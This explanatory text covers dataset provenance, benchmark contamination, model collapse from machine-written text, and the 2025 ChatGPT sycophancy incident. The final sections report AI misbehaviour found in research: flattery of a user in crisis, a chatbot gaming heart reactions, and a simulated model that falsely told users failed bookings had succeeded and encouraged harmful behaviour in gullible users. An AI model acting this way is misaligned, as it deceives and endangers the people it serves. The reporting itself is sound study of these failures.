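The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, checked the records of more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*). On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of datasets had no stated licence, and more than 50% of licence labels were wrong. A wrong licence label doesn't make a model less accurate, but a licence is one of the easiest facts about a dataset to record, so hosting pages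 that mostly lack one are unlikely to be reliable on harder matters such as who collected the data and how.

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to images, with captions. Software had gathered the links, and no person could have looked at more than a tiny fraction of the images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that 3,226 entries were suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

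That is fewer than one entry in a million, so a random sample of 100,000 images would have had only about a 5% chance of including even one. Thiel found them by starting with entries that LAION's own filter had rated as probably unsafe and comparing the images with databases of known abuse material. The comparison used perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture.

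LAION took the dataset down that month, along with an older, smaller one. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Thiel recommended that companies stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, describing this as the planned retirement of old research models. By then many people had downloaded the model, and other copies stayed online.

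### How to build a lineage graph

Developers often build new datasets for language models from older ones, especially for post-training, the stage in which a pretrained model learns to follow instructions or solve problems. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these relationships as a graph. Each node is a dataset, and each edge runs from a source to a dataset built partly from it.

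The researchers started with 83 widely used text datasets on Hugging Face and used language models to repeat the following steps:

1. Read the dataset's description page and follow its links to papers, code and blog posts.
2. List the datasets from which the developers built it, leaving out those mentioned only as comparisons or tests. For each source, note the kind of reuse, a confidence level and the passage that supports the link.
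3. Merge different names for the same source, delete any source that seems to be newer than the dataset itself, and send doubtful links to a human expert.
4. Put each source in the queue and treat it in the same way. Stop at datasets that have no sources or date from before 2020.

The finished graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets come from longer chains of earlier datasets than general ones do, with an average depth of 2.92 steps compared with 1.05, because developers keep rewriting and extending the same few collections of problems.

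The graph makes accidental repetition easy to find. The developer of open-instruct-v1 included both self_instruct and Alpaca, which has self_instruct among its own sources. Li and colleagues compared the records and found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had redundancy above 1%. The COVID-19 collections also repeated data, and a graph like this would have revealed the overlap before anybody compared images.

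The method has errors of its own. For example, the graph dates FineWeb, a huge collection of web text, to September 2021, although Hugging Face released it in 2024. Wrong dates matter because step 3 deletes links based on the dates in the graph.

### How Caco-1.3M inherited benchmark questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. If the questions leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model may do well by memorizing them, much as an X-ray model can memorize a duplicate image.

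Caco-1.3M is a training set of about 1.3 million mathematical examples. It does not directly include Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, but its developers used two earlier datasets that do, DeepScaleR and Big-Math. Li and colleagues searched all three datasets for exact copies of 4,406 Omni-MATH questions.

| Training set | Omni-MATH questions found | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
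| DeepScaleR | 3,502 | 79.48% |
| Big-Math | 2,554 | 57.97% |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,672 | 37.95% |

Caco-1.3M contains 37.95% of the benchmark's questions (1,672 of 4,406), but these make up only about 0.13% of the training set. A developer who read a thousand random examples from it would expect to find one or two Omni-MATH questions, and would probably not recognise them.

The figure is also a minimum, because an exact search misses reworded questions. It does not show the effect on test scores, which Li and colleagues did not measure. If a model solved 40% of unfamiliar questions and 90% of those it had seen in training, its score on Omni-MATH would be about 59%, or 19 points too high. If it learned nothing from the leaked copies, its score would be correct.

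A link in the graph is weaker evidence of contamination than an exact match between datasets. One chain runs from the benchmark TheoremQA through three other datasets to DeepMath-103K, and then to a sixth. But the developers of DeepMath-103K describe it as decontaminated, and it is not among the datasets for which Li and colleagues report exact matches, so the benchmark questions may well have been dropped before reaching it. The graph is most useful for deciding where to search, but confirming contamination still requires comparing the datasets' contents.

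### Tracing individual training questions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from the questions themselves. They studied datasets for a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. Many of these datasets were released without a public record of their origins.

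The researchers first put all the questions into the same format. They then computed a hash of each one, a 40-character code that is the same for identical texts and different if even one letter changes. They went through the datasets in order of release and recorded where each code first appeared. For questions without a match, they used a language model to search for questions with a similar meaning, and a person checked the candidates. If more than 1% of questions still had no source, the researchers looked for missing datasets and started again.

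The researchers traced more than 99.7% of 1,450,827 questions to 20 original sources, such as a competition or a website. Most of the datasets were variations on the same material. The researchers also found 36,148 training questions that were at least 90% similar to a question in one of 14 mathematics benchmarks. They saw many more leaks at around 80% similarity, so the true number of leaks is probably higher.

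Huang and colleagues then trained models on two of the datasets with and without the leaked questions. The average score was slightly higher without them in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, even though one would expect removing leaked questions to lower scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that leaked questions may be poor training material.

This result is reassuring, but it does not show that leaks are harmless to a benchmark. The average covers seven benchmarks but excludes Omni-MATH, most of which is in one of the two training sets. A leak could greatly raise the Omni-MATH score without affecting this average. The researchers also do not report repeating the training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

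### Tracking who contributed each record

A lineage graph can show that a dataset contains Wikipedia text, but not which lines a particular editor wrote. Developers need to know which lines those are if the editor asks them to remove them. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that tracks this information. The developer registers each source and its authors in advance. When the data pipeline writes a training record, the tool hashes the record and stores the hash next to the source. Searching for an author's name then returns every record from the sources that list that author.

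Xue tested this on 10,000 pages of Chinese Wikipedia. One contributor had worked on 99 of them. A developer who knew only that this person's work was somewhere in the dataset would have had to discard all 10,000 pages to remove it, 101 times as many as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 pages, discarding the whole dataset would have removed only 1.3 times as many as necessary.

The factor of 101 makes record-level tracking look more useful than it was in this test. Each record came from exactly one page, so a list of pages and their contributors would have identified the same records. The tool is more useful where one record combines several sources, or where the pipeline packs many documents into a single file and discards the names. It slowed processing by 1.3% to 19% on Wikipedia data, depending on the software and the amount of data, and by up to 41% on source code from the Linux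 kernel.

A precise list also doesn't remove anything from a trained model. Xue tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen records. After the more effective of two methods, the model could still complete between 50% and 88% of the targeted answers from partial prompts, depending on the contributor, compared with 76% before unlearning. These results come from single runs on one small model, but they suggest that Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have been hard to repair even with a complete list of the illegal images.

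### What each method misses

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, consent, collection method, known faults | False answers, and changes that other people make later |
| Exact hash | Identical copies | Recompressed images and reworded text |
| Similarity search | Altered copies | Originals that are not in the search, and copies below the chosen threshold |
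| Lineage graph | Shared ancestors and likely routes of contamination | Sources that nobody mentioned, and whether a given record survived |
| Record-level tracking | The source and contributors of each record | Everything that happened before tracking began |

Exact hashes would have been a poor way to find duplicates in the COVID-19 collections, because contributors had converted most of the images to other formats, which changes the hash. Similarity searches work better on converted images, but chest X-rays of different people look much alike, so a loose threshold would probably remove many images that are not duplicates.

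None of the content searches would have caught the age difference between the COVID-19 and pneumonia patients, because those images had nothing in common except their use in one training set. A datasheet would have revealed the difference if the developers had read it. A lineage graph would at least have shown that the two groups came from different collections. Such a graph can also show that a dataset contains text written by other models, if the dataset's developers disclosed it.

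### Why records cannot be rebuilt afterwards

Huang and colleagues reconstructed provenance after the fact under unusually favourable conditions, so other developers may not be able to do the same. The questions were short, the likely sources were public, and identical text is good evidence of a common origin. Even so, they inspected every dataset by hand and could follow only a few branches back to about 2014, partly because older papers and files had disappeared.

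A match shows where the same text appeared before, but not how it got from there into the new dataset. If a question occurs in three older datasets, its hash doesn't show which one the developer copied or whether the author agreed to the copying.

Other facts were never in the data, such as which patients in the readmission example got a nurse's call. No later search can recover them, so a feedback loop that depends on them stays hidden. Xue's tool cannot add provenance to existing datasets either, because it needs to have recorded the originals before they were edited. When it had done so in a test, it reconnected 96% to 98% of the edited records to their sources.

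A language model's parameters do not link back to its training data, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, so the trained model cannot help trace where the data came from. The developers of the leading models also keep their sources secret, so outsiders cannot start the kind of search that Huang and colleagues made.

### Evidence that documentation prevents failures

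There is good evidence that missing records cause trouble, but much less that better records prevent it. The clearest case of records helping comes from Sambasivan and colleagues. Two people working on fish farming had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so they planned the collection in advance and took detailed notes. When they later found a fault in the data, a note of the time of a lunch break helped them diagnose it, which saved a large part of the dataset. The example is convincing, but it is a single case that the researchers heard from the people involved.

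The experiments on language models offer only indirect support. Li and colleagues used their graph to assemble a training set from original sources, and the set scored higher than eight others on two measures of variety. They did not test whether a model trained on it performs better. Huang and colleagues did train models on an improved dataset, replacing leaked questions with new ones from a source that other developers had rarely used. The average score rose from 29.3% to 29.6% for the larger model and from 15.0% to 15.7% for the smaller one. Some of these small gains may come from the choice of new questions, because the researchers picked ones that a model was likely to learn from.

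No study here compares how often similar projects fail with and without datasheets. Such a study would be difficult because teams that document their data carefully are probably careful in other ways too.

Some of the failures happened even though the information existed. Roberts and colleagues were able to establish that the pneumonia patients were small children, so the 16 papers could have established it too. Li and colleagues' graph relies entirely on public documents, so developers had already described every route it found from Omni-MATH to a training set. In these cases, nobody checked the information before merging the data. For the same reason, a legal duty to disclose training data will prevent few failures unless somebody reads the disclosures. The stroke and diabetes datasets, by contrast, had no record of their origins to check, but 124 papers used them anyway.

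## Language models trained on machine-written text, from 2023

A dataset's records may also fail to show whether a person or a machine wrote the text. This has mattered much more since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models learn largely from web pages, and people now publish a lot of machine-written text on the web, so each new model may learn partly from the output of older ones. If this feedback loop runs for long enough, the models' output can lose rare content and variety, which researchers call model collapse.

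### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. A program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. It then draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fits again, and repeats.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean is always a little closer to the sample than the true mean is, so the estimate is slightly too low on average. With n numbers, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, or 99% of it when n is 100. Each further round starts from the previous estimate and loses another 1% on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about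 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the 1% bias but doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this version, in which the expected variance stays constant but the variance in each run goes to zero. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a variance that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends up at 99% of where it started. The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so a loop with a million numbers per round lasts about 10,000 times as long as one with 100.

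Rare values disappear first. If the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean has not moved, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are about a third as common as before. Values more than three original standard deviations away drop from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

### How long a rare word survives

The same thing happens with words. Suppose a very simple language model learns only how often each word occurs in its training text, then writes a new text of the same length for the next model to learn from. A word that occurs once in a long text has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one. After that the model gives it a probability of zero, and it can never return. (Hardt's result that retraining preserves a stable signal doesn't apply, because it assumes that no kind of case disappears from the data.)

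Suresh and colleagues work out the chance that a word survives k rounds. If it occurred λ times in the original text, and is still rare relative to the whole, the chance is about

1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

| Occurrences in the original text | Survives 1 round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
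| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

This is slow. Even with two new generations of models a year, reaching the last column would take 50 years. The process can be slower still in real language models, because they give some probability to text they have never seen. It can also be much faster, because developers often generate text in ways that favour the most likely words.

### Nine generations of a small language model

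Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the feedback loop on a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. The data were Wikipedia articles from a collection named wikitext2. They released an earlier version in 2023, and *Nature* published the paper in July 2024.

The researchers trained the model further on the real articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and used it to generate another, and so on up to generation 9. They ran each experiment five times.

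Perplexity was measured on real test articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model predicts the next token about as well as an even guess among 34 options. Training on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, performance got worse "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either the two levels or the size of the increase. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the deterioration was minor.

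The text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare content, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original data.

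This experiment is good evidence that collapse can happen in a language model, but a poor guide to how fast it would happen in a large one. OPT-125m is tiny, and the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. The method therefore discarded rare continuations before each round of training. The researchers wrote that they could easily replicate the result with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

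### Keeping the old data

The mathematics in the *Nature* paper also assumes that each generation learns only from the newest model's output. (The paper originally misstated this assumption, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected the error in *Author Correction*.) Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it.

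Researchers trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then trained each new generation using stories that earlier models had written. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on test stories rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to the previous ones, the error stayed level or fell for every model size tested.

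For a simple linear model, they could prove why. Write c for the error of the first model, which sees only real data. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is cn. If data accumulate, it is

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. The output of generation i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its random error shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² to the squared error.

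Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore considered a third case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error as a multiple of c.

| Generation | Replace the old data | Larger, but all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
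| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Adding more synthetic data slows the growth of the error, but the error stops growing only if the old data are kept. This works even though the original data make up only 1/G of the total at generation G, or 1% after 100 generations, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out.

Accumulating data is much closer to what developers do. They have no reason to delete old books or web crawls. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first three Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. People also keep writing new text, which neither version of the experiment includes.

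But the proof covers only random errors. Suppose every generation's output is also off by the same amount b in the same direction, for instance because the developers always generate text in a way that drops unlikely words. With accumulated data, generation i adds b/i to the total shift, which reaches about 4b after 100 generations and keeps growing. Replacing the data each time gives a shift of 99b. In an experiment with images of faces, the error rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

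Other theoretical results are mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a task-dependent upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data. Some of the disagreement is over definitions, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of "model collapse" in the literature, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to a few types.

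### One real data point per round

In May 2026, King's College London announced a paper in *Physical Review Letters* on how little real data is enough to prevent collapse. According to the announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single data point from outside the loop prevents collapse "in all cases".

In the preprint *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions. In each round they fitted a model to M numbers it had generated and m numbers from outside. With maximum likelihood, the model always collapsed when m = 0. When m = 1, it could settle into a stable pattern however large M was, but they say this depends on the details of the model and the source of the outside data.

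Avoiding collapse is also a low bar. One of their examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls a helpline gets in an hour. If the true average is ϑ₀, their result implies that the fitted average keeps fluctuating around ϑ₀ with a standard deviation of

√(ϑ₀/2m).

For a helpline with ten calls an hour and one real hour of data per round, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 2.2 calls. Averaging the calls from just two real hours would be equally accurate. Using a million self-generated hours per round would not improve the estimate, while using 100 real hours per round would reduce the standard deviation to 0.22. One real data point per round can keep the model from collapsing, but an accurate model needs plenty of real data.

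Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and may behave differently. According to King's College London, the group has found similar behaviour in one other class of models and hopes to test neural networks next.

### Training less on confident predictions

Another 2026 paper changes the training method instead of the data. Parker (2026) reports in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that it appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an earlier preprint, *ForTIFAI*. They noticed that a language model assigns higher probabilities to its own text than to unfamiliar text, so their method ignores every token the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. In the bell-curve example, this amounts to discarding numbers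 near the mean, which widens the next curve. If the threshold is too low, the variance may grow without limit.

Researchers tested the new method over six stages on small Llama and Gemma models. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the whole dataset and the researchers added a new batch of human text. One test measured whether the model still ranked true statements from its training text above false ones. With the new method, it took over 2.3 times as much synthetic data to make the models collapse.

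This only delays the damage, and the set-up is pessimistic in two ways. Real web pages stay online in their original form, whereas the experiment rewrote the human text again at every stage. Each stage also involved up to ten passes through the data, and a later experiment suggests that this repetition causes much of the damage.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers, for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became overconfident, and accuracy among the fifth of its answers in which it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

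The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how varied its word choice is, fell by 60% over four rounds. Sumit and colleagues traced most of this to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a common setting that drops the least likely words when the model writes. When they removed both, the entropy stayed flat. They ran that version only once, but the result fits the bell-curve theory, in which an unbiased loop has no expected drift and loses variety only slowly, by chance. Five rounds would be too few to show that loss.

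Sumit and colleagues also tested the method from *ForTIFAI*, which kept the model's confidence close to where it started but did not clearly make that confidence a better guide to which answers were right. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model keep only outputs in which it has high confidence. Sumit and colleagues tried keeping the more confident half of the answers in a single run, and the overconfidence got worse.

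### The share of machine-written web pages

The best recent estimate of how much web text is machine-written comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. In the first half of the year, the share was about 9% for .com addresses, 5% for .org, and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

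The 10% figure includes many pages from before ChatGPT existed. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date that software can read, and those pages are not a random sample. Common Crawl also under-represents sites that require payment or a login.

Estimates for articles alone are higher. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 49.9% of articles were mainly AI-generated in early 2026, and finds that the share had been close to half for five quarters.

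These figures don't measure the share of machine-written text in any company's training data, because developers filter web pages and add other sources. But they suggest that the web is very different from the training data in experiments where machine-written text replaces all other text.

### Collapse in released models

No study appears to have shown model collapse in a released model. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite an analysis that found machine-made images in LAION-5B, which is evidence of exposure but not of collapse. The leading models improved rapidly through 2026 while the share of machine-written pages kept rising, which rules out late collapse in those models so far.

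A rising average score is much weaker evidence against early collapse, because accuracy on rare topics can fall at the same time. The pedestrian detector in the earlier example similarly failed on rainy nights despite a good overall score. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a particular weakness came from machine-written text, because developers keep their training data secret.

Developers also use synthetic data on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories as the "real" data in their experiments, although OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories.

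Deliberate training on machine-written text differs from the collapse experiments partly because the source is often a fixed model that does not learn from its students. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output, and finds that a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if that data ultimately comes from stable sources.

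Second, developers filter the output, and a good filter adds information from outside the loop. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts and a program keeps only the correct solutions, the next model learns from a set with no wrong answers. However, Sumit and colleagues cite work in which the gains from an outside checker level off or reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable. Filtering for correct answers also does nothing to preserve variety, so developers who want variety as well have to specify it separately.

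### How to detect the problem

A developer who wants to know whether machine-written text is harming a model first needs text that is almost certainly human. The simplest source is a web crawl from before ChatGPT's release, such as one from 2021, because later crawls can include pages written before or after it. Old crawls gradually go out of date, so developers also need a way to recognise human text written since 2022.

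Labeling generated text would be the most direct way to identify it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the companies that build and deploy language models share information about where text came from. Another option is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the generating software adds to its output, but Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few companies have adopted watermarks.

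Without labels, developers have to rely on detectors, which make mistakes. *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* reports a test in which a detector named Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that the testers had generated with GPT-4o. At those rates, if 100,000 of a million pages were machine-written, the detector would remove 99,400 of them and 37,800 human pages, so about 28% of the discarded pages would be human writing. If those human pages have an unusual style, the filter removes some of the rare content it was supposed to protect.

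Detectors probably miss far more machine-written text in practice, because people edit it and use many different models. The methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* compares two detectors from the same company on 62,370 pages. They agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages were human-written and easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, they agreed on fewer than half of the pages that either one flagged. The main detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, probably by mistake. Errors of this size are a serious problem for a developer deciding which pages to delete, though they have little effect on a trend across half a million pages.

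The developer also has to test the model itself. One test sorts human text from before 2022 by how rare its words or facts are, then compares successive models separately on each group. Another gives each model the same prompt many times and counts the clearly different answers. Sumit and colleagues' check on the most confident answers also takes little compute. Reliably detecting a drop in accuracy on rare facts from 60% to 50% takes about 400 questions about such facts per model, whereas an ordinary test of 1,000 questions, 1% of them about rare facts, has only ten.

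## Chat assistants trained on user approval and on their own answers, from 2025

Machine-written web pages can enter a language model's training data by accident. Developers of chat assistants also create feedback loops on purpose, by training new versions on earlier versions' answers and on users' ratings of those answers. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures in this process, one that made ChatGPT flatter its users and another that filled its answers with mentions of goblins.

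OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on example answers written by people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. The weights on these signals are effectively part of the specification, because they determine what the model does when the goals conflict.

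### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. In one case reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

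Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident. (Sycophancy is the usual term among researchers for flattery and undue agreement.)

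The update included fresher data, better use of memory from earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a formula that shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's total reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards.

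In an invented example, a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers before this stage, β is 2, and flattering answers earn 0.5 less reward than honest ones. Training then cuts flattery to 3.9%. If three changes each add 0.2 to the reward for flattery, any one of them alone leaves flattering answers earning 0.3 less than honest ones, and training cuts flattery to 5.7%. With all three, flattering answers earn 0.1 more than honest ones, and training raises flattery to 12%. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

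### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's offline tests covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company then ran an A/B test on a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures were close to what the new reward had trained the model to increase, so the test was unlikely to show that approval was a poor proxy for helpfulness. The care-management algorithm similarly looked accurate when its developers tested it on spending.

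Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, and three employees recalled a chat channel set up to discuss its sycophancy.

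In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The two accounts agree that the company relied on good numbers despite subjective doubts.

According to the text that Georgetown Law reproduces, the Model Spec already had a rule that the assistant's job was to help people, not to flatter them or always take their side. But OpenAI had no launch test that a flattering model would fail, so the rule could not stop the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a rival developer, had built such a test in 2022.

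The rollback was only a partial remedy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and these included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases were not confined to the few days HH was in use, so they do not measure the harm done by that update.

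The main fault was a specification gap, because OpenAI used users' approval as a measure of helpfulness and had no test for its rule against flattery. Missing provenance mattered less, because OpenAI knew where the ratings came from, although a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user liked the answer's accuracy or its praise. There was also a feedback loop, since users rated the model's answers and those ratings helped train the next model. However, OpenAI has not shown that flattery grew over several rounds of this loop.

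### Experiments on training for approval

The best evidence that approval ratings can change a chatbot in this way comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a Love reaction (a heart emoji). They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested each live on at least a million prompts.

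| Weight on Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Love reactions are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

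Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests, so more accurate predictions would not have solved the problem. Han and colleagues defend user feedback because paid annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. These are good reasons to collect ratings, but a high rating is not enough to show that an answer is good.

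Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the full feedback loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, a small Llama model talked to simulated users, who gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers retrained the model using that feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated that answer higher.

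In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it, even when they made up only 2% of users, while it treated the others normally. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no change. Even if the model harmed all of that 2%, a test on 1,000 typical users would find only about 20 bad conversations. The set-up probably made these users easy to identify, because the researchers had another model write hints of gullibility into their backgrounds. The experiment shows that such targeting is possible, but not how often it would happen with real users.

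### How strongly people prefer agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker and less consistent pattern when they also checked whether agreement was appropriate.

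In three collections of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The two shares of comparisons differed by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where the user was right, such as when they made a correct factual claim.

The exceptions matter for training on user ratings. When users made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT are probably more like the Arena votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so the differences measure what people chose, not what a model would learn.

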